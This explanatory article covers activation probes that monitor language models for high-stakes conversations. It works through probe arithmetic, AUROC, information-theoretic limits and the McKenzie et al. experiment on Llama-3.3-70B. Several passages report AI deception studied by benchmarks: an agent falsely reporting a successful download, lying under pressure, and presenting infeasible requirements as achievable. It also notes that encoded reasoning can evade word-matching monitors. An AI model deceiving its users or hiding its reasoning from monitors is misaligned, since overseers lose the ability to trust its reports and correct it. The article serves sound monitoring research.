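# Detecting high-stakes conversations from a language model's hidden states

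## What a probe is and what makes a conversation high stakes

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers first built probes to study how neural networks work internally, and developers now also use them to monitor deployed models. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a lot depends on what the model does, such as requests for medical advice. The probes did about as well as mid-sized language models that classified the text directly, and used far less compute. Researchers have since studied how well that result holds for models that use tools, and whether the numbers inside a model contain any information that isn't in the text of the conversation.

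### From tokens to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Each layer also uses the vectors of earlier tokens to compute an update, so the hidden state at the word "dose" can differ between a question about a toddler and a question about a tomato plant. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

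McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. Each of its hidden states consists of 8,192 numbers, so a 100-token message produces 819,200 numbers at every layer. Probes usually read only one layer. The Llama probes read a layer in the middle part of the model, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also used the middle of Google's model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

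### How a linear probe scores a hidden state

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the bias. Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 8,192, the weights were (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and the bias was 0.5. For the hidden state (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. Adding the bias gives 1.0, and the sigmoid of 1.0 gives a score of about 0.73. For the hidden state (0, 1, 1), the weighted sum is −1.5, the total with the bias is −1.0 and the score is about 0.27.

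A probe must combine the weighted sums from a conversation's many tokens into one score. The simplest method is to average them before applying the sigmoid. If the two hidden states above made up a whole conversation, the average would be −0.5, the bias would bring it to zero, and the score would be 0.5. With averaging, one alarming sentence has little effect on the score of a long, otherwise harmless conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared averaging with several alternatives.

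To train a probe, researchers collect labeled texts, run them through the language model, save the hidden states, and adjust the probe's weights w and bias b until its scores fit the labels. The language model itself stays frozen. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one, where p is the probe's score. A score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 if the conversation is high stakes and 1.31 if it is not. A probe that is accurate on new texts shows that the label can be decoded from the hidden states, but not that the model uses the information.

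### From diagnostic tool to monitor

The term "linear probe" goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without changing it. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block. Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault in a deliberately unreasonable 128-layer network, which had a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

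In those experiments the probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict. Alain and Bengio noted that probes could also be fitted to other labels, and safety researchers have since done this extensively. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier probes for deception, hazardous information and truthfulness. A survey of the field in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds refusals, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is scored) and attacks on multi-agent systems. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed probes for detecting cyber misuse that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

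A monitor uses the same arithmetic as a diagnostic probe but is harder to get right. Researchers use a diagnostic probe to study a fixed set of examples. A monitor scores unlabelled traffic that may look quite different from the training data, and someone has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm.

### What counts as high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define high-stakes interactions as contexts which indicate that a model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Their examples are general-purpose chatbots that give investment or medical advice. Whether an interaction is high stakes depends on the situation, as far as the text reveals it, and not on the user's motives or how well the model answers.

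A pair of messages from the training data illustrates the idea. In the first, a member of a small coastal community pleads for help gathering evidence against a chemical plant that is illegally discharging waste into the sea. In the second, an anxious teacher asks how to revive pupils' enthusiasm for a school composting project. Both messages sound worried and concern the environment, but only the first involves irreversible damage.

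To generate such situations, the researchers varied 17 "impact factors". Some are possible losses, such as permanent harm, financial consequences and loss of reputation. Others are reasons why judgement might fail, such as vague information, a lack of expertise or too much trust in an automated authority. The category therefore covers somewhat more than the size of the possible damage, and the researchers call it fuzzy, subjective and dependent on context. In practice, they counted a conversation as high stakes if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated it so.

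High stakes are easy to confuse with several related properties, for which other researchers build separate detectors. For example, a patient who has taken her blood-pressure tablet twice and asks whether to skip the evening dose is in a high-stakes conversation, even though she has no harmful intent.

A *harmful request* asks the model to help with wrongdoing, such as writing code that will spread through a company's network and encrypt its files. Harmful requests are often high stakes, but a high-stakes request need not be harmful. A hospital administrator who asks how to stop that same code has just as much at stake. A stakes monitor should flag both requests, while a misuse monitor like that of Kramár and colleagues has to tell them apart, which is hard because defensive questions about security closely resemble offensive ones.

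A *deceptive answer* misrepresents the situation in pursuit of some goal. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a successful download after its tool returned a message that the file does not exist. The report is deceptive whether the file is a tax record or a recipe, but the stakes depend on which it is.

A *wrong answer* is a false answer. A model can give one without lying, for example when it gives the wrong year for a battle because it has the wrong year stored. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this distinction by pressuring a model to misstate a fact, then asking about the same fact several times in neutral terms. It treats a consistent reply to the neutral questions as the model's belief. It counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and counts the belief as an inaccuracy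 if it contradicts the facts. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software work, recording a hallucination or capability failure rather than deception when a model fails to notice that a requirement is impossible.

### Why monitor for stakes

In a post about their study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues give two reasons for detecting high-stakes conversations. The first is that mistakes do more harm when the stakes are high, so an operator who cannot check every conversation closely can at least check those in which a bad answer would hurt somebody. The second is that knowing the stakes helps rank other alarms, because a deceptive reply about a drug interaction is more urgent than one about a film.

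Their other reason is that high stakes go together with pressure, and that models under pressure behave less honestly. The link between pressure and dishonesty is well supported. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier, and no model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Newer models still have this problem. Xu and colleagues gave nine models, most of them released in 2026, the same tasks in a neutral and an "induced" version. In tasks with tools, the deception rate rose from 2.2% to 36.8% for GPT 5.6-Sol and from 9.3% to 36.0% for Claude Opus 5. However, these figures combine four kinds of inducement: pressure (which in this benchmark includes high-stakes requirements), incentives, conflicting goals and weak oversight. Models also deceive without pressure. Liu and colleagues found that when seven models had recognised requirements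 as infeasible or conflicting, they still presented them as achievable in 49.88% of cases, without any added inducement.

The link between high stakes and dishonesty is less certain. McKenzie and colleagues compared stakes ratings with deceptive behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. The two rose together in some datasets but showed no clear relation in others, including MASK. In one dataset, higher stakes went with less deception. The model had to tell an auditor about a possible breach of the rules, and it appeared more likely to do so when the breach was serious. On MASK, stakes ratings were related to whether a prompt applied pressure, but this may be partly because GPT-4o detected attempts to elicit a lie and rated those prompts higher. A high stakes score is therefore poor evidence that the model is deceiving anyone, and the better argument for a stakes monitor is that errors have more serious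 consequences when stakes are high.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can use the model's input, its output, or the hidden states in between. Which of these works depends on the property being monitored. The question about the double dose is high stakes before the model starts its reply, so a monitor can detect the stakes from the input, but a false report of a download doesn't exist until the model writes it. Hidden states are available both before and during the reply, and because the model computes them anyway, a probe adds very little computation.

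Text monitors use the words of a conversation rather than the hidden states of the monitored model. The simplest ones count words. The stronger ones are themselves language models, which developers set up in two ways.

A *prompted* monitor is an ordinary language model instructed to classify the conversation. Kramár and colleagues let the model reply and then extracted a yes-or-no decision from the reply. McKenzie and colleagues found that models often refused to comment on unpleasant material, so they computed a score without generating a reply. They used the probabilities the model assigned to two continuations, one labeling the conversation high stakes and the other labeling it low stakes.

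To build a *finetuned* monitor, a developer replaces the last part of a language model, which normally predicts the next token, with a linear classifier and trains the whole network on labelled examples of the task. Like a probe, the monitor ends in a weighted sum of hidden states, but those hidden states belong to a separate model, which has to process every conversation again.

### Two ways to grade a monitor

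Suppose that a monitor has scored ten conversations, five of them high stakes and five low. The conversations and scores are invented.

| Score | Conversation | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together | High |
| 0.91 | An engineer asks how to contain a break-in on a network | High |
| 0.84 | A novelist wants a scene set in an emergency ward | Low |
| 0.77 | A pensioner asks about putting all his savings into one share | High |
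| 0.65 | A tenant has until tomorrow to answer an eviction notice | High |
| 0.52 | A student wants a summary of a film about a bank collapse | Low |
| 0.40 | A cook asks how to rescue a split sauce | Low |
| 0.33 | A walker jokes about the odd mushroom he has just eaten | High |
| 0.21 | A family wants names for a kitten | Low |
| 0.08 | A teacher wants a rhyme about autumn | Low |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random high-stakes conversation scores above a random low-stakes one. Pairing each of the five high-stakes conversations with each of the five low-stakes ones gives 25 pairs. The patient and the engineer each score above all five low-stakes conversations, the pensioner and the tenant each score above four, and the walker scores above two. So 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Guessing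 would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

An alarm needs a threshold, which AUROC does not use. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of high-stakes conversations that a monitor catches when its threshold is set so that a given share of low-stakes conversations trigger false alarms. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must be above the novelist's score of 0.84, and the monitor catches two of the five high-stakes conversations, or 40%. If the operator accepts one false alarm among the five low-stakes conversations (20%), the threshold can drop to 0.6 and the monitor catches 80%. To catch the walker as well, the operator would have to accept a false-positive rate of 60%.

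The two measures can differ widely. If the novelist's request had scored 0.99, the AUROC would fall only to 0.72, but a monitor allowed no false alarms would catch none of the high-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% alongside AUROC, taking 1% as an example of what users might tolerate. A rate that low is hard to measure on little data. One of their test sets has 86 doctor-patient conversations, half of them low stakes, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.3%.

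## Theory: what hidden states can hold that text does not

A language model computes its hidden states from text. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao proves that a probe reading those states cannot find anything that an ideal reader would miss, where an ideal reader sees everything the model has processed and has unlimited computing power. Real monitors all have limited computing power and limited knowledge of the monitored model, and many see only part of the text. Any of these limits can make a monitor miss something that a probe could detect.

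### The information ceiling

The proof measures uncertainty in bits. A label with two equally likely values, such as high and low stakes, has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a label whose value is certain has none. In general, the uncertainty (entropy) of a label Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the label's possible values y. H(Y | O) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone has read O.

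In Gao's argument, O is all the text available to the monitor when it gives its score, and A stands for the hidden states. The model is frozen, so its weights θ stay the same and it computes the hidden states by a fixed procedure, A = f_θ(O). Y can be any label. The conditional mutual information

I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A)

measures how much the hidden states reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who has already read the text. The proof that it is zero takes two lines:

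1. Since A = f_θ(O), the text O fixes A, and so H(Y | O, A) = H(Y | O).
2. Therefore I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O) = 0.

A model usually picks its words at random according to the probabilities it has computed, but this doesn't affect the result, because the chosen words become part of the text.

The same reasoning applies to alarms. If a rule h turns hidden states into alarms, an unlimited reader can compute h(f_θ(O)) from the text alone and raise the same alarms. So the best rule for the text is at least as accurate as the best rule for the hidden states.

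Hidden states don't lose information from the text either. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed that the vectors of BERT, an early language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that a similar condition holds for the type of model behind current chatbots. If training starts from random weights and follows standard methods, two different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token with probability one. This can fail if, for example, someone deliberately gives two tokens the same initial vector, and the proof doesn't cover models with rounded (quantized) weights. The researchers found no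 two prompts with the same hidden state in billions of comparisons on six models.

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that recovers the text from the hidden states. It goes from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state, so it needs the hidden states at every position. The last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt in principle, but they left an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one text can be the right answer.

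### An example in bits

Suppose an assistant with access to a company's files receives one of two equally likely instructions. One is to delete the only backup of a clinic's patient records, which is high stakes, and the other is to delete some duplicate holiday photos, which is low stakes. The assistant replies "Done." in either case.

| What the monitor reads | Uncertainty left about the stakes | Information gained |
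|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The answer | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The hidden states | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The prompt | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The prompt and the hidden states | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The model gives the same answer to both prompts, so the answer contains no information about the stakes. The stakes can be determined from the hidden states, which differ between the two prompts. But they can also be determined from the prompt itself, so someone who has read it learns nothing more about the stakes from the hidden states.

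The ceiling also applies when the text is ambiguous. If the instruction is to delete "the old folder" and nothing in the conversation indicates what the folder contains, that information cannot be recovered from the hidden states either.

### When the monitor sees only the answer

The example shows the simplest way outputs can lack information that hidden states contain, but it depends on counting only the written text as output. Before the model writes "Done.", it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of "Done" might be 0.97 after the instruction about photos and 0.94 after the one about patient records, and a monitor with access to these probabilities could tell the two prompts apart.

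*Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a system trained on next-token probabilities could in many cases reconstruct a hidden prompt exactly or produce a very similar text. A model's probabilities may thus contain information that is missing from its words. Some information seems easier to find further inside the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes on the residual stream recovered information beyond the next-token predictions, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence or the correct answer when the model had given a false one.

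An answer-only monitor is too weak a baseline for a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, because a company that can read a model's hidden states normally has the prompt as well. If the probe beats a monitor that sees only an answer such as "Done.", giving that monitor the prompt may work just as well as using the probe.

### When part of the text is missing

The proof requires O to include everything the model used to compute A. A monitor may lack the developer's system prompt, the results of tool calls, or reasoning that the model writes before its answer but the operator hides. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice, and a tool then returns the amount. A monitor that reads only the user's message can't distinguish a payment of $40 from one of $400,000, however much computing power it has. The hidden states after the tool's reply reflect the amount, so a probe may be able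 to distinguish the two payments.

Unlike a system prompt, hidden reasoning is generated partly at random, so even a perfect reader of the prompt cannot predict its exact words, and the later hidden states depend on those words. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, compared probes with a simple classifier based on the words of the prompt. The probes were only modestly better before the reasoning but much better after it. By then, however, the hidden states also reflected the reasoning, which was not part of the text classifier's input, so the larger gap could come from the extra text rather than from any special property of hidden states.

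*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how much the missing reasoning can matter for labels that depend on the model's output. If an ideal monitor reads the reasoning Z as well as the prompt X, its accuracy rises by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), where I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning adds about the label Y, in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If the reasoning adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain nothing if it can't interpret the reasoning.

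When researchers report that a probe has outperformed a text monitor, it is easy to overlook that the monitor may not have seen all the text. Gao therefore requires researchers who make this claim to state what information the text monitor lacked. Giving the probe and the text monitor the same text is a cleaner test of what the hidden states contribute.

### When the monitor has limited computing power

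GPT-4o assigned McKenzie and colleagues' stakes labels by reading the conversations, so the text contained the information needed for those labels. When a text monitor sees the same text as the probed model, hidden states can help only by making the label easier to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a way to measure this advantage. Ordinary information theory assumes a reader who can apply any rule whatsoever. Xu and colleagues instead specify a family V of rules that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Each rule f takes an input x and gives every possible label y a probability f[x](y). The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the lowest average loss that any rule in the family can reach or approach:

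H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without X. The family must include rules that ignore X, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, a probe's cross-entropy loss on new examples gives an estimate of H_V(Y | X), apart from the change from natural logarithms to base 2.

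Computation can make information usable. Suppose a water tank has an inlet valve and an outlet valve. If both are open or both are closed, the level is stable. If only the inlet is open, the tank overflows, and if only the outlet is open, it runs dry. Let a and b be 1 when the inlet and the outlet, respectively, are open and 0 when they are closed, with all four combinations equally likely. Someone who knows a and b can tell exactly when the tank is in danger, so together they contain 1 bit of information about danger. But a linear probe on a and b can do no better than assign every case a 0.5 probability of danger, so the information usable by this probe is 0 bits.

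Now suppose that a network computes a third number, ab, which is 1 only when both valves are open. The sum a + b − 2ab is 1 in the two dangerous cases and 0 in the two safe ones, so a linear probe that also receives ab can separate the cases perfectly. The usable information rises to 1 bit, even though ab is computed from a and b and adds no new information.

Encryption is the extreme case, and Xu and colleagues use it as their main illustration. An encrypted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is almost useless to any realistic reader. Decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with ordinary information theory, in which processing a message can never add information to it, because processing makes the existing information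 more usable.

A language model's hidden states sometimes represent the meaning of encoded text in a form that a probe can detect. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) studied a model that wrote its reasoning in an encoded form. To build a probe for a person or a US state, the paper took the hidden states after a short plain text containing the name and subtracted the hidden states for random words. It then compared the probe with the hidden states from the encoded reasoning. In the middle layers, similarity peaked near encoded mentions of the same name. A word-matching monitor would have failed on the encoded text unless someone decoded it first.

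*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about a label but encode it in such a complicated way that little of it is usable. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

### The dispute over what probes measure

Pimentel and colleagues questioned whether probing makes sense at all, because if hidden states contain exactly as much information as the sentence, researchers can use a perfect probe to learn about language but not about the representation. They also argued that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

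Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues showed that real probes fall well short of perfect. The team estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained after a probe had read either BERT's vector for the word in its sentence or a fixed vector for the word alone. In theory, the BERT vector is at least as informative, because it identifies both the word and its context. But for Turkish, the estimated uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 bits with the fixed vector. The team attributed such results to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data, and called for a rigorous measure of how easily probes can extract information.

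Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that estimating mutual information had never been the goal of probing. They proposed measuring usable information instead, which increases when a model makes a property easier to read. Their argument is more relevant to monitoring, where compute and ease of extraction matter. A probe can be useful even if a reader with unlimited compute could infer the same property from the text.

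Hewitt and colleagues also introduced conditional probing, which measures what hidden states add to a baseline. It trains one probe on the baseline and the hidden states together and another on the baseline alone, and reports the difference between their scores. Comparing a probe trained only on the hidden states with one trained only on the baseline can mislead when each source contains something the other lacks. For example, a probe on the hidden states might be good at detecting dangerous tool calls while a word-count model is good at recognising medical questions. If medical questions are more common, the word-count model will score higher even though the hidden states would improve the detection of dangerous tool calls.

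The choice of method can change the conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues looked for part-of-speech information in ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. When they subtracted the baseline's score, the lower layer had 0.20 bits more than the baseline and the upper layer had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent gap between the layers came from information that the baseline already supplied.

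An operator who already runs a text monitor needs the conditional comparison, which measures what a probe would add to the existing system. The gain depends on the strength of the text monitor and the amount of training data. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), adding hidden states to a set of other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the confidence interval for the gain included zero. Gao describes a gain of this kind, when it holds up on new data, as "restricted predictive value". Such a gain is evidence that the probe helps a particular text monitor, but not that the model has private information or hidden intentions.

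### When the label is the model's own next action

Without access to a model's weights, it is harder to predict what the model will do next than to rate the stakes of a conversation. The information ceiling still applies, but the proof assumes an ideal reader who knows how every label relates to every text. For a label such as "the agent will delete the file", this means knowing how this particular model responds to every conversation. Someone with the weights can find out by running the model, but anyone else has to guess from its past behaviour.

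Suppose a model deletes a file with probability 0.8 and asks for confirmation with probability 0.2. Someone who knows these probabilities still has an average loss of 0.72 bits when predicting the action, because the choice is random. An outsider who considers both actions equally likely has an average loss of 1 bit. The extra 0.28 bits come from not knowing the model's probabilities. A probe on the hidden states could recover some of that difference, but even a perfect probe could not remove the 0.72 bits, because the model has not yet made its random choice.

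Anwar and colleagues call this source of error the information gap and distinguish it from elicitation error. Their monitors use a model's reasoning to detect some property of its output, such as whether its code cheats on a test. A monitor can fail because it mispredicts the output (the information gap) or because it misclassifies an output it predicted correctly (elicitation error). The sum of the two limits how far the monitor can fall below an ideal one. A model that monitors itself predicts its outputs with the right probabilities, which removes the information gap but not elicitation error.

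Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. The information gap would matter more if a model reasoned in a private code. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to reason this way was its own best monitor. A probe on hidden states draws on the same internal computation as the model's next action, but the formal result doesn't extend to probes, because a probe has to learn from labelled examples how to read that computation.

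Tests of this idea need labels that come from the model's behaviour. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) probed the hidden state just before an agent's next action to predict whether the agent needed to compress its history or recall something from earlier. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall, compared with 0.758 and 0.549 for a classifier that used only metadata such as conversation length. However, a separate language model supplied the labels by judging when each operation was needed. The study shows that hidden states can reveal an agent's needs before it acts, but it doesn't test whether they predict what the agent will do.

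### Whether the model uses what a probe can decode

A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of the information. In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) traces the problem to how researchers train probes. They train the probe after the language model, and the probe's score does not depend on what the model does with its hidden states. Researchers have recovered a significant amount of information even by probing networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In another study Belinkov describes, a property had the same value in every example used to train a model, so it could not help with the model's task. Probes could still learn the property from the model's representations.

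Control tasks address a related concern, that the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

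| Probe on ELMo | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network was much better at memorising random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about the representation. Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorisation is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising.

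Control tasks don't transfer directly to stakes. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A word such as "bank" appears in both training and test data, so a probe can reuse a tag it has memorised, but most conversations appear only once. A more useful control for conversations targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state taken from a model's reasoning would help the model answer directly. States from earlier in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases at the layers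 studied, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model. For a stakes probe, researchers could shuffle labels within each topic to check that the probe does more than recognise medical or financial conversations.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene on its hidden states. In an ablation test they remove the direction that a probe reads and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is the probe's list of weights and x a hidden state, the altered hidden state is

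x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w.

The probe in the earlier example has weights w = (1.0, 0.5, −2.0) and bias 0.5. For the hidden state x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the weighted sum w · x is 0.5 and w · w is 5.25. Subtracting (0.5 / 5.25)w from x removes the probe's direction and leaves about (1.90, −1.05, 0.69), which has a weighted sum of zero. Every other hidden state is altered in the same way, so the probe now gives them all a score of 0.62. The model then continues its computation from the altered states. If its answers stay the same, it probably did not depend on that direction.

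Removing one direction may not be enough, because other directions can hold the same information. Belinkov describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues (2021) repeatedly trained a new probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the direction it found. They then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing some properties that probes could read very accurately made little difference. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) had earlier used a probe to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences designed to test this. Probes can therefore find information that a model uses, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

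*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) defines activation patching, another kind of intervention, as replacing a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from another run and measuring the effect on the output. In the example of the deleted files, researchers could insert a hidden state from the request about patient records into the run on the request about photos. If the assistant then asked for confirmation, the inserted state would have caused the change, but possibly because the requests differ in some way other than their stakes.

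An operator who wants a person to review dangerous conversations can use any signal that predicts the stakes, whether or not the model relies on it. Someone who claims that a model answers more cautiously because its hidden states represent high stakes has to change those states and show that the answers change too. Such causal evidence doesn't replace testing the monitor, because a probe could read a direction that strongly affects the model's answers and still miss high-stakes conversations of a kind absent from its training data. Finding those failures requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses conversations that differ in source or kind from the training data.

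## The main experiment: reading stakes from Llama-3.3-70B

McKenzie and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) trained their probes to recognise high stakes using messages that GPT-4o wrote for the purpose. They tested the probes on conversations from six other sources, including medical reports, social media posts and attempts to misuse chatbots. An operator may face a similar gap between training data and real traffic, because examples of the most serious conversations can be scarce.

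### How GPT-4o wrote the training data

When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, the messages relied too heavily on certain words to convey the stakes. They therefore had GPT-4o generate situations first and then write messages about them. Each prompt for a situation combined a topic, a group of users and one of the 17 impact factors. One prompt specified the environment, teachers and students, and permanent harm. GPT-4o replied with two situations of similar length, one about a class that traces dead fish on a beach to a chemical plant and one about pupils who lose interest in a compost bin.

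GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two as similar as possible. For this pair, the prompt asked for a question in English from someone who sounds vulnerable. The results were the messages from the coastal community and the anxious teacher. Other prompts asked for different tones, languages, styles and lengths. The final dataset has 8,000 messages:

| Feature | Number of messages |
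|---|---|
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Style | Third person 1,924; a character's perspective 1,680; question 1,518; response to the situation 1,501; prompt to a language model 1,377 |
| Approximate length | 20 words 2,940; 50 words 2,359; 100 words 1,664; 200 words 1,037 |

This variety makes it harder for a probe to treat anger or length as a sign of high stakes. For example, the angry messages include both a high-stakes complaint about negligence on a construction site and a low-stakes tirade about friends who can't decide where to have dinner. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers trained probes on part of the data, such as the messages in one language or tone, and tested them on the rest. None of the four features had a significant effect on accuracy.

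GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message, and its own confidence in that rating, from 1 to 10. The researchers removed messages with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. In one ambiguous message, the writer argues for disclosing an error but doesn't say what it was. Finally, the researchers trained a classifier that only counts words, and removed messages dominated by the words it relied on most.

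A different problem with training data from a language model is that too much of it can make probes worse. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam, starting with one to ten real spam emails and having GPT-4o mini write more. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of spam emails this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold with generated emails made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the probes had begun to learn the style of the generated text.

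In their experiment, GPT-4o mini generated the spam but not the other messages, so a probe could identify spam by the model's style. The stakes data are less vulnerable to this shortcut because GPT-4o wrote both the high- and low-stakes messages. A probe could still learn a version of high stakes that applies only to messages like GPT-4o's, which is why the tests on other data matter.

### The six test sets

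McKenzie and colleagues took their test conversations from existing datasets. Only ToolACE consists of synthetic conversations.

| Dataset | Contents | Test conversations | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between users and chatbots, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 | 23 |
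| ToolACE | Conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed reports by doctors | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts, many about mental health conditions | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The training messages average 99 tokens and have only one turn, whereas three of the test sets contain conversations with several turns. The vocabulary is different too. McKenzie and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

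KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)),

where P(t) and Q(t) are the frequencies of token t in the test set and the training set, and the sum runs over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. The divergence is zero if the frequencies are identical. It was 0.02 for synthetic messages held back from training, 0.82 for Aya Redteaming and 2.50 for MTS Dialog, with the other test sets in between.

The test sets are easier than real traffic in that they leave out ambiguous conversations, which an operator's monitor would also have to score. GPT-4o rated the test conversations in the same way as the training messages, and the researchers again discarded those with middling ratings or low confidence. They then balanced each set so that half of it was high stakes. The monitor's AUROC would probably be lower if the test sets included the ambiguous conversations.

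The researchers also used separate samples from four of the datasets while designing the probes and choosing prompts for the text monitors. They had no such samples for Aya Redteaming and Mental Health, so these two datasets are the strictest tests of whether the probes work on unfamiliar data.

### From token scores to a conversation score

To choose a layer, McKenzie and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training messages into five parts, trained a probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of Llama's 80 layers and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which had performed best in an earlier round.

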